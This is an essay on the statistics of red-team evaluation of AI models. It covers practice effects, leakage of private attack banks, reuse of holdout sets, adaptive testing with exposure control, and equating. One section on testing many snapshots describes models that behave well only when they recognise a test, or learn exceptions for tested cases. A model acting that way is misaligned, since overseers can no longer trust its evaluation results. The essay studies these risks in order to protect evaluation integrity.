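Let M be the extra time that the new release requires, and P the time that testers save in their second session because of practice. In group 1, practice helps with the new release, so the difference is M − P = 60. In group 2, practice helps with the old release, so the difference is M + P = 140. Therefore

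M = (60 + 140) / 2 = 100 minutes and P = (140 − 60) / 2 = 40 minutes.

An evaluator who tested the releases only in the order they came out would see just the first row and report a difference of 60 minutes. The testers' practice would hide the other 40 minutes of the model effect.

This calculation assumes that practice saves the same amount of time on both releases, but the table suggests it doesn't. If the groups are equally skilled, practice saved 20 minutes on the old release (60 − 40) and 60 minutes on the new one (180 − 120), a difference statisticians call unequal carry-over. Alternatively, practice may have saved 40 minutes on both releases, and group 2 may have been 20 minutes slower on each. The four averages can't distinguish between these explanations, although random assignment makes a large difference in skill less likely when the groups are big.

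The pattern is simpler in ratios. The new release takes three times as long as the old one in both the first session (180 / 60) and the second (120 / 40), and practice cuts the time by a third for both releases. Since the carry-over is proportionally equal even though it differs in minutes, it would be better here to report this threefold ratio.

Ratios will not help if attacks transfer mainly in one direction, and the contest results suggest that they often do. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers who start with a more robust new release may therefore already have an attack that works on the old one, while those who start with the old release may learn little that helps against the new one.

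Suppose unpractised testers need 60 minutes to break the old release and 180 to break the new one, so the true difference is 120 minutes. Group 1 starts with the old release, learns nothing useful from it, and still needs 180 minutes for the new one. Group 2 starts with the new release, then reuses its successful attack to break the old one in 10 minutes. The differences are now 120 and 170 minutes, and their average of 145 is too high. The ratios, 3 and 18, are even more misleading. Medical researchers can often wait for the first drug to wear off, but testers won't forget a working attack during a short break. The safest solution is to compare only the first sessions, which requires more testers because it compares different people.

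Even the first sessions are fair only if the testers start with similar experience of both releases. If they spent last year attacking the old one, both groups start with an advantage against it that neither random assignment nor the crossover can remove. The evaluator should recruit people who have attacked neither release, or at least record which testers have attacked either one.

Some testers will fail to break a release before their time runs out. Suppose five people have up to 240 minutes each to attack the new release. Three succeed after 60, 100 and 180 minutes, and two fail. If the evaluator leaves out the failures, the average time is 113 minutes. Counting each failure as 240 minutes raises the average to 164. Both averages are too low, because the two unsuccessful testers would have needed more than 240 minutes. If everyone breaks the old release in time, either average will understate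 how much the new release has improved.

The median is 180 minutes no matter how long the other two testers would have taken, so it is safe to report as long as more than half of the testers succeed. A report could instead divide the total time by the number of successes, which gives 820 / 3, or about 273 minutes per success. This works only if the chance of success per minute stays constant, and learning during the session would change it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, doesn't need that assumption. It estimates the share of testers who have not yet succeeded after each length of time.

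In a crossover, testers who succeed early also get less practice. A tester who breaks the first release in ten minutes has learned less about attacking it than one who works for four hours, whether or not the longer attempt succeeds. The evaluator can reduce this difference by having everyone continue for the full session and recording when each tester first succeeds.

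## How fast a private test loses its value

Suppose an evaluator publishes none of its attacks and draws a random tenth of the item bank for each round. The developer can log whatever testers send to its servers, so each round exposes some items. An item has a 0.9 chance of escaping one draw and a 0.9^t chance of escaping t draws. On average, the share of the bank that has reached the developer after t rounds is therefore

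1 − 0.9^t.

The exposed share of items is 10% after one round, 41% after five and 65% after ten. We should expect the next form to contain the same share of exposed items. If new attacks still succeed 15% of the time, but the developer has cut the rate on exposed items to 5%, the sixth form will give an ASR of about 0.41 × 5 + 0.59 × 15 = 10.9%. The score improves by about four points, although the model resists new attacks no better than before.

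Exposure depends on the number of draws, which can exceed the number of releases. If the evaluator tests three candidate versions before each release, each on a separate draw, five releases take fifteen draws and expose 79% of the bank. An evaluator who never repeats an item avoids overlap between draws but runs out of items after ten. Exam organisations use exposure-control algorithms to balance these two problems.

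### What scores reveal

If the evaluator can run the model on its own hardware, the developer never has to see the attacks, but it still learns something from each score. Suppose the developer submits two versions of the model that are identical except that the second refuses every question about chemistry. If the ASR on a hidden form of 200 attacks falls from 12% to 7%, the developer can work out that ten of the 24 successful attacks were about chemistry without seeing any of them.

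ARC-AGI is a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions used the same 100 hidden tasks and gave participants about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that participants could infer features of the hidden tasks from how their scores changed when they modified a submission. Both papers describe the risk of overfitting to these tasks, but neither measures how much occurred.

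For the next version of the benchmark, the organisers made two sets of 120 tasks, one for scores during a competition and one for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the first set may leak because testers have sent it to commercial models. The second set protects one competition's final ranking, but if the organisers reuse it every year, each year's results will reveal a little more about it.

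A developer can also fit a hidden set without trying to learn anything about it. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true ASR of 12%, tests them all on the same 200 hidden attacks and releases the one with the lowest ASR. If chance affects each version independently, the winner will have an ASR of about 8% on that form, or below 7% if there are 100 versions. On a fresh form, its ASR will be back at 12%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same attacks, so the real effect is probably smaller.

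The problem gets worse when the developer uses earlier results to build the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss, and reserved half of them for testing as a holdout set. No classifier can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set.

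*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how fast such errors can grow with the number of submissions, k. If someone chooses all k versions before submitting any and then picks the best, the error grows roughly with the square root of log k. If someone submits random guesses and combines those that happened to score well, the error can grow with the square root of k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first error by about 1.4 and can multiply the second by 10.

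### Two rules for releasing scores

Both papers propose ways to reuse a hidden set while revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues call their main method Thresholdout. In a red-team evaluation it would work like this:

1. The developer has a practice form, which it can use freely, and the evaluator keeps a hidden form.
2. The evaluator scores each submitted version on both forms.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the evaluator blurs with random noise, the developer receives only the score on the practice form.
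4. If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden score with some noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

With a threshold of about four points, if a version had an ASR of 6% on the practice form and 8% on the hidden form, the developer would usually receive the answer 6% and learn only that the two forms roughly agree. If a version had an ASR of 2% on the practice form and 12% on the hidden form, the developer would receive an answer near 12%, which is a sign that they have fitted the version to the practice form.

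Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out, no matter how the developer chooses its versions. The noise hides the influence of any single item. The evaluator can answer a huge number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The proof assumes that the hidden items are independent random draws from the stated population.

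The proof also requires a very large hidden form. For 100 queries, a budget of five, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 28 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with only 10,000 holdout records and a threshold of four points. An evaluator with 200 attacks could still use the procedure, but the proof's guarantee would not apply.

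The Ladder was designed for competitions with a public ranking and has no practice form:

1. The evaluator keeps the best score published so far and chooses a step size.
2. It scores each new submission on the hidden form.
3. If the new score beats the best one by more than the step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, it publishes the old best score again.

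If the step is two points and the best ASR so far is 12%, a version that scores 11% receives a published score of 12%, and one that scores 9.5% receives 10%. The published score can change only a limited number of times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the private test.

Blum and Hardt prove that the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, even if the developer adapts to every answer. The error bound grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, and shrinks with the cube root of the number of items. The guarantee doesn't cover the other submissions, and it also assumes independent random items. With 100 submissions and a step of five points, guaranteeing an error of at most ten points with 95% confidence requires about 40,000 items.

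Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, it showed only a small bias, while the usual practice of publishing every score failed badly. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, and the evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulation.

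Neither rule stops test items from leaking when the evaluator sends them to the model. This kind of leak doesn't matter in a Kaggle contest, where participants already have the test questions and only the answers are secret. In a red-team evaluation the attacks themselves are secret, so the rules help only if the evaluator runs the model on its own systems or the provider keeps no record of the prompts. Near-copies of one attack also violate the assumption that test items are independent.

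Detailed reports can weaken the protection further. The Ladder assumes a single score, but a safety report may score fraud, weapons, self-harm and other topics separately. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight as they like. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, and each of them can reveal something new. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed for k submissions grows with log k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the evaluator needs about √k items per criterion, as many as it would need to answer k adaptive queries accurately.

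Allouah and Duchi also attacked the results of four language-model benchmarks, using systems that send each question to one of two models. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its best score on the hidden set was too high by an average of 4.1 points across the benchmarks. When it saw the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had matched on all tasks, the average was 8.4 points. Both figures are near-worst cases, taken at the 90th percentile of repeated trials. In the second condition, 95% of the attacks produced a system that came first on the hidden set but not on fresh data.

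The deliberate attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a red-team evaluator would normally allow. Ordinary reuse has often done less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and studies in which image-recognition models largely kept their relative progress on new test data. They leave open how often detailed feedback causes the problem in normal development. An evaluator can still reduce the risk by publishing the overall ASR each round and giving results by topic less often.

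### Testing many snapshots

Developers also reuse tests during training. Suppose a developer runs the same alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, on many snapshots of a model. The developer adjusts the training after each failure and releases a snapshot once it passes nearly all the tests. The released model will have passed whether it is safe, has learned exceptions for the tested cases, or behaves well only when it recognises a test. The pass is therefore little evidence of which is true.

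How much the evidence weakens depends on what the developer does after a failure. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example. Imagine that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, that 90% of aligned models pass a test, and that only 10% of misaligned ones do. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model which passes is aligned:

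(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, the probability likely stays near the original 10%. Training on the test may therefore remove the information that a pass would provide if the developer only discarded models that failed.

Adjusting snapshots falls between these cases. The developer learns from a failure what to change and doesn't start again. If the adjustments raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50%, the probability that a passing model is aligned is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. Starting again is also less effective than the example suggests if all the available methods share the same flaw, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the post.

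A developer that keeps adjusting a model until its own search for bad behaviour finds nothing has fitted the model to that search, even if the search is mainly adaptive and not a fixed list of cases. An adaptive search is harder to overfit, though. A clean history across earlier snapshots is also better evidence than a single pass, because a model that hides its faults would have had more chances to reveal them.

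A safer approach is to hold some tests back until the end. But if the model fails them, the developer will want to fix the problem and test again, and from then on those tests are also part of development. They stay useful longest if the developer uses them rarely and learns only whether the model passed.

### A game between evaluator and developer

Repeated testing also reveals which kinds of test the evaluator uses. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer. A task is anything that gives a model a score, such as a benchmark or, in red teaming, a family of attacks. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants good performance on every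 task that matters to society, including tasks the evaluator does not know about.

A fixed, published set of tasks fails because the developer gains nothing from working on any other task. If the evaluator announces that it will test only resistance to chemistry and hacking requests, hardening the model against fraud won't raise the score. Truong and colleagues prove that, whenever the evaluator doesn't know every relevant task, a fixed set can lead the developer to build a model that is worse for society than the best possible one. This can happen even if no test prompt leaks.

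If the evaluator draws the tasks at random and keeps its list secret, the developer has to spread its effort over everything it thinks might come up. It may even prepare for an unusual risk that the evaluator has never thought of, because it can't be sure what the evaluator knows. If the developer's expectations about the test match what matters to society, aiming for a high score produces the best model for society.

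The advantage shrinks as the developer sees more draws. Truong and colleagues define misalignment as the gap between the best achievable performance on society's tasks and that of the model the developer actually chooses. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round from a universe of |F| tasks, they show that after t rounds the misalignment is at most

4B · kt / (kt + |F|).

Here B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The proof assumes that the developer knows all the tasks, sees each draw, and starts with the right idea of how much each task matters. It gives this starting belief as much weight as |F| observations. After kt observations, the evaluator's draws account for a share kt / (kt + |F|) of the developer's belief, which limits how far the belief can move from society's needs.

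With k = 20, |F| = 400 and t = 5, the developer has seen 100 draws, so the fraction is 100/500, or one fifth. The bound is one fifth of its 4B ceiling, or 0.8B.

The formula gives an upper bound, so this does not mean that the test has lost a fifth of its value. The real misalignment may be much lower. Misalignment can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once kt is more than a third of |F|, which here happens in the seventh round. The proof could also use a tighter estimate of the effect of a wrong belief, which would halve the bound to 0.4B in this example.

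The result also applies to kinds of task, not individual prompts. The formula doesn't measure the gain from memorising 20 attacks, which may help a developer on those 20 without revealing which families the evaluator prefers. Truong and colleagues tested the formula in simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, and not on red teaming. They used the results of 48 AI models to construct 400 tasks that drew on eight skills. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which covered four of the skills. As the theory predicts, misalignment grew from round to round, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. But the developer was simulated too, so we don't know how quickly a real one would learn or respond.

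### Noisy scores or faster leakage

Drawing fewer tasks would slow the leakage but make the scores noisier. If scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ and the evaluator has many tasks to draw from, the standard error of the average over k tasks is about σ/√k. The table uses σ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with |F| = 400 and five rounds.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of one round's score | Tasks drawn in five rounds | Bound on misalignment |
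|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 points | 25 | 0.24B |
| 20 | 7 points | 100 | 0.80B |
| 80 | 3 points | 400 | No information (2B, above the maximum of B) |

Halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the number of tasks that best balances noise against leakage, but it adds the variance of the score directly to the leakage, which gives noise little weight. For σ = 0.3 and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its task mix each round, the formula gives about two tasks per round. The standard error would be 21 points, far too large for most comparisons between releases.

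The evaluator can partly avoid this trade-off by adding new kinds of task. New prompts from the old families don't help, just as they don't when a test's design leaks. If the evaluator uses incident reports and audits to find what its tests miss, and shifts its task mix accordingly, the developer's old observations go out of date. With 20 tasks per round and a tenth of the mix replaced each time, the developer never has more than about 200 useful observations. The fraction in the formula then levels off at 200/600, or one third, instead of rising towards one.

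Corrections also make the developer's learning less harmful. As the evaluator's mix comes closer to what matters in real use, a developer that learns the mix learns the right priorities. In the simulations with correction, misalignment first rose and then fell, and faster correction kept it lower.

Evaluators add new kinds of task slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Evaluators also have to keep some of the old task families in each form so that rounds stay comparable.

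## Limiting how often each attack is used

Good attacks take time to write, so an evaluator has to ration them. Exam organisations face the same problem with test questions. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (Stocking, 1993) describes how organisers of paper exams limited how often they reused a test form and how often a candidate could retake the test. Computerised adaptive testing needed new methods because candidates can take the tests at any time and the item banks are large and expensive to produce.

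### How an adaptive test picks its items

In an adaptive test, the computer chooses each item in the light of the answers so far. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, describes the procedure:

1. The computer starts with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, often the average score.
2. It picks an item that suits this estimate, and the test-taker answers it.
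3. It updates the estimate.
4. It returns to step 2 until the test reaches a fixed length or the estimate is precise enough.

In an adaptive test, test-takers spend little time on items that are far too easy or too hard for them. Adaptive tests are often 30% to 50% shorter than ordinary ones of similar accuracy, according to Han's *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* (2018).

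The best-known way to pick the next item is to take the one with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down θ. In the two-parameter logistic model, an item's information is

a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, when the model resists the attack half the time. It is zero for an attack that always or never works, so using that attack adds no information. Information also grows with the square of the discrimination a, so items with high a provide much more of it. The standard error of the estimated θ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

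Here are three attacks on a model with θ = 1.

| Attack | a | b | P | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

B and C match the model's robustness exactly, but A gives three times as much information as B. Ten attacks like A reduce the standard error to 0.36, while the evaluator would need 32 attacks like B for the same precision.

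A also beats B for every model with a θ between about −1.5 and 1.9, so nearly every model will face A. Han calls this way of choosing items "greedy" and says that working exams rarely use it. In a simulation where 2,000 people each took 20 items from a bank of 400, greedy selection never used more than half of the bank and used the items with high discrimination far too often.

### Exposure rate and test overlap

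An item's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. The average rate over the whole bank is just the test length divided by the size of the bank, so it doesn't show whether a few items do most of the work. Test overlap, the average share of items that two tests have in common, does. For a large number of tests with k items each, it is about

(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_J²) / k,

where r₁ to r_J are the exposure rates of the J items in the bank. If a computer draws 20 items evenly from 400, every rate is 5% and the overlap is also 5%. If it always draws from the same 40 items, those have a rate of 50% and the overlap is 50%, but the average rate over the bank is still 5%.

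*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap for ATLAS, an adaptive test of language models' general abilities. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative and normally stops when the standard error is low enough. The table shows the results at its strictest setting, next to the overlap we would expect if it used all items equally.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Average test length | Overlap with even use | Measured overlap |
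|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 7.6% | 17.3% |

On HellaSwag, the tests overlapped about as much as if ATLAS had drawn them evenly from only 360 of the 5,600 items. This overlap is an average that includes pairs of very different models. Successive releases from one developer are likely to be closer in robustness, so they would probably share more items than the average pair.

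### Five exposure controls

**Random choice among the best few** means that the computer ranks the items by information and draws one at random from, say, the top five. This reduces precision only slightly, but it is a weak control because an item not drawn on one turn can be drawn on the next. An item that stays in the top five for ten turns has a 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% chance of appearing in the test. In the worked example for Han's SimulCAT program, which drew from the best five, one item appeared in more than 2,700 of 5,000 tests, while 164 of the 300 items never appeared.

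The **Sympson-Hetter method** sets a ceiling on every item's exposure rate and separates selecting an item from administering it. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the computer selects an item in 80% of tests. The item then gets a filter value of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Whenever the computer selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and administers the item only if the number is below 0.25. Otherwise it sets the item aside for the rest of that test and tries the next best one. The item therefore appears in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of tests.

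Filtering one item makes the computer use others more often. The computer now passes over the first item in 60% of tests, so a runner-up that it used to select in 15% of tests might be selected in as many as 75%. The runner-up then needs a filter value of about 0.27, which in turn increases the use of other items. Test organisations therefore simulate thousands of tests, adjust the values, and repeat until no item exceeds the ceiling. Van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, explains why this can take a long time and may never produce acceptable values. Organisations also have to start again whenever they change even one item in the bank.

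A ceiling works only if the bank is large enough. Exposure rates always add up to the test length, so a 20-item test with a 20% ceiling needs at least 100 usable items. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) also points out that a ceiling on popular items does not guarantee that neglected ones get used.

A ceiling on an item's overall exposure rate can still allow heavy use within one group. An item given to every test-taker in the top tenth by ability, and to nobody else, has an exposure rate of only 10%. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lewis and Stocking, 1995) proposed controlling exposure separately at each level of ability. Each item has a filter value for each level, and the computer uses the one that matches its current estimate of the test-taker's ability.

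This control reduces precision more than the other four. When Han applied a 20% ceiling within each of six ability groups, the standard error rose sharply below θ = −1.5 and above θ = 1.5, where the bank had few items of suitable difficulty. An evaluator of AI models would lose the most precision on the newest and most robust releases, because few attacks are strong enough to be informative about them.

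**Stratification by discrimination** reserves the most discriminating items for the end of the test. For a nine-item test from a bank of 90, the computer divides the items into three groups of 30 by their discrimination. It then takes three items from each group, starting with the least discriminating group, and each time chooses the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

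Sharp items are saved for later because early estimates of the test-taker's θ are poor, and a sharp item gives little information when its difficulty is far from θ. An item with a = 2 gives 1.0 units of information when its difficulty matches θ, but only 0.07 when it is two units off. An item with a = 0.5 gives 0.06 when matched and 0.05 when two units off. In Han's simulations, stratification kept every exposure rate below 20% without any other control. But it needs a large bank and a fixed test length, and if the sharp items are also the hard ones, the computer must also balance difficulty across the groups.

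**Eligibility limits in shadow tests.** A shadow test is a complete test that the computer assembles before each question, even though it will use only one new item from it. Fink, König and Frey (2024), in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, set out the steps for an international test of school students:

1. The computer assembles a full test that satisfies every rule about length and content, includes all items already used, and has the most information at the current estimate.
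2. It administers the most informative unused item from that test and puts the other unused items back in the bank.
3. It updates the estimate and assembles a new shadow test.

This suits red teaming because a form needs a fixed mix of attacks as well as precision. For example, an evaluator could require at least five attacks on each topic and no more than two from the same template.

Exposure control then becomes one more rule. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, by van der Linden and Choi, describes how the computer randomly makes some items ineligible and automatically adjusts the probabilities to keep exposure below a chosen limit, so that an overused item becomes eligible less often. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap on the fly* presents a version of Sympson-Hetter that updates itself during live testing and also limits test overlap.

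All these methods trade precision for security. The loss of precision depends heavily on the item bank, so Han recommends estimating it with simulations. Tests that only decide between pass and fail often choose the items that are most informative at the pass mark. Because the pass mark is the same for everyone, everyone tends to get the same items. *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection* (Huebner, 2012) shows that this overexposes many of them. An evaluator who asks only whether a release is safe enough to publish would have the same problem.

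### Ten attacks instead of hundreds

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to responses from up to 192 language models. They counted as correct the response that each benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from three quarters of the models, then tried short tests on the rest.

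About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on three benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful). The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Running ten items cost 97% to 99% less than running the hundreds in the full benchmarks.

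The advantage over random choice shrinks quickly as tests get longer. With 25 items it was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptive items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 items, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones from the start.

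These results show that short tests can rank a wide range of models, from small open ones to large commercial ones. Comparing two successive releases is harder. Ten attacks like A give a standard error of 0.36 for each release, and so about 0.5 for the difference between them. That is as large as an improvement from θ = 1 to θ = 1.5. The evaluator would need about 40 such attacks for that improvement to be twice its standard error.

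A short test also can't replace a different kind of benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single trait explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, since refusing more often improves the HarmBench score but worsens the other. These findings are much better evidence against a single θ for all safety tests than the small differences in Anthropic's results, though they concern fixed prompts and not skilled attackers.

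Chance also makes some items look more informative than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to one half of the language models and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. After the researchers added assumptions that rule out extreme values, the items kept 68% and 76%.

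### How short tests concentrate exposure

Neither study reports exposure rates, but we can derive limits from how the tests work. Both studies always chose the most informative item and started every model from the same estimate. Every model therefore gets the same first item, which has an exposure rate of 100%. A model either passes or fails each item, so there are at most two possible second items and four possible third items. A six-item test can use at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 different items. That is about 1% of AIR-Bench, no matter how many models take the test. Two releases that respond in the same way get the same items.

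Fixed short tests concentrate exposure even more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three 25-item tests, one for each trait, so every model takes the same 75 items and the rest of the suite is never needed. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend fixed subsets when simplicity and comparability matter most, as they often do in repeated evaluations.

Each exposed item also distorts the score more in a short test. On a test of ten attacks with a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model that resists seven gets an estimated θ of 0.92, and one that resists nine gets 1.60. A developer who trains the first model on two of the three attacks that succeeded can therefore raise its estimate by 0.68, more than the genuine improvement in the example above. On the full 296 HarmBench items that the study used, the same two attacks would change the score by only 0.7 percentage points.

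An adaptive test partly corrects for this by giving harder attacks to a model that resists more of them, but a fixed short test does not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to monitor models throughout development, and they have published their item data. Publishing item data is reasonable for benchmarks that are already public, but if the set is private, a developer could use a list of the most informative items to decide which attacks to train on first.

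### Do the exam methods suit AI developers?

Exposure control in exams rests on several premises about test-takers, and most of them fail for AI developers.

Exams have many test-takers, and each sees only a small part of the item bank. If 100,000 people take an exam with a 1% ceiling on item exposure, at most 1,000 of them see a given item. An AI evaluator may test only five releases from one developer in a year, and an attack with a 20% exposure rate has a 67% chance of appearing in at least one of those tests. A ceiling that works well as a long-run average therefore gives little protection over a few rounds.

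Someone who sees an exam question once may forget it or recall it wrongly, but a developer that logs its queries keeps the exact attack. One use can therefore expose an attack completely, and a second use adds almost no further exposure. An exam question with an exposure rate of 20% is much safer than one with a rate of 80%, but two attacks with those rates are equally exposed if the developer has logged both.

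People who see an exam question mostly don't take the next exam, so a leak usually does harm when candidates pass questions on to others. A developer comes back with its next release, so it can benefit from attacks it has already seen without anyone passing them on. Competing developers don't normally see each other's logs, so an attack that one has seen may still be new to another, unless someone has published or shared it.

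Human test-takers have limited time and get tired, so a shorter exam is valuable in itself. Li and colleagues point out that language models don't have these limits. They also say that models are free of practice effects, but this overlooks what the developer learns between rounds. If programs run the attacks and judge the responses, an evaluator can often run 50 random items instead of ten chosen ones. Short tests save more when human experts have to write the attacks or check the answers.

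Evaluators can still use the information formula and the rules for balancing content, which don't depend on these premises. They need something stricter than ceilings on exposure rates, because those ceilings work only if the premises hold.

### Counting uses per developer

An evaluator should record which developers have seen each attack. If it tests ten developers once each and uses an attack against two of them, the attack's exposure rate is 20%, but the other eight developers haven't seen it. With this record, the evaluator can leave the attack out of the next test form for those two developers and still use it for the other eight.

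A bank of attacks lasts longer if the evaluator only avoids repeating an attack with the same developer, instead of retiring it after one use with any developer. With 1,200 attacks and 100 per round, the evaluator can run 12 rounds with each developer. If it retired every attack after one use, six developers would use up the bank in two rounds each.

The record has to list everyone who could have logged the attack, including any company that forwards the evaluator's requests. If anyone publishes the attack or shares it with several developers, the evaluator should mark it as exposed to all of them. Attacks built from the same template should share an entry.

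The evaluator should then cap the number of times each attack is used, not the rate. Han describes a similar method for exams, called the fade-away method, which counts how often each item has appeared and makes it less likely to be selected as it nears a lifetime limit. For a developer that logs its queries, the natural limit is one round. The evaluator can run the old and new releases on the same attacks within that round, because the second run exposes nothing new. However, successive rounds will have no attacks in common, which makes their scores harder to compare.

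Evaluators should keep the most informative attacks for the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Routine checks during development can use a larger number of less informative attacks. At P = 0.5, an evaluator needs four attacks with a = 1 to replace one with a = 2.

Saving the best attacks for the most precise comparisons makes those comparisons shorter, but it doesn't increase the total amount of testing a bank can support. Suppose a bank has 40 attacks like A and 1,000 like B, and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.36 for a model with θ = 1. The evaluator can run four tests of ten attacks like A and about 31 tests of 32 attacks like B, in any order. But if the evaluator uses up the attacks like A on routine checks, a comparison precise enough to detect an improvement of half a unit will take about 130 attacks like B. That may be too many if experts have to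 check every response in the last week before a release.

Waiting also has a drawback, because attacks become less informative as models become more robust. Attack A gives 0.79 units of information at θ = 1 but only 0.07 at θ = 2.5. An evaluator that saves it for several years may find that almost every new model resists it, even though no developer has seen it. After each round, the evaluator should therefore recalculate how informative its reserved attacks are for the latest models, and use the ones that will soon be too easy for models to resist.

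## Parallel forms and equating

If an evaluator never gives a developer the same attack in two rounds, every round needs a new form. A change in the score may then mean only that the new form is easier or harder. Exam organisations face this problem every year. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 40-item test whose mean score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, with a different form each time. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the later form was easier or the later candidates were better. Exam organisations therefore make their forms as alike as they can and then adjust the scores for the remaining differences.

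### Kinds of equivalence

Two forms are strictly parallel if every test-taker has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. Test theory also defines several weaker kinds of equivalence. The table shows them for three models that, on average over many runs, would resist 70, 80 and 90 of 100 attacks on the old form. "Tau" is the usual symbol for the true score.

| Kind of equivalence | True scores on the new form | Error variance |
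|---|---|---|
| Strictly parallel | 70, 80, 90 | Same as on the old form |
| Tau-equivalent | 70, 80, 90 | May differ |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | 65, 75, 85 (always five lower) | May differ |
| Congeneric | 60, 75, 90 (a straight-line relation) | May differ |
| Nominally parallel | 78, 74, 88 (no fixed relation) | May differ |

Forms are nominally parallel if their writers followed the same specification, even if the resulting forms differ. A formula can correct for a constant difference or a linear relation between scores on two forms, but not for the change in the last row, where the two weaker models have swapped ranks. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that equating corrects for a form's overall difficulty but not for items that happen to suit some test-takers better than others.

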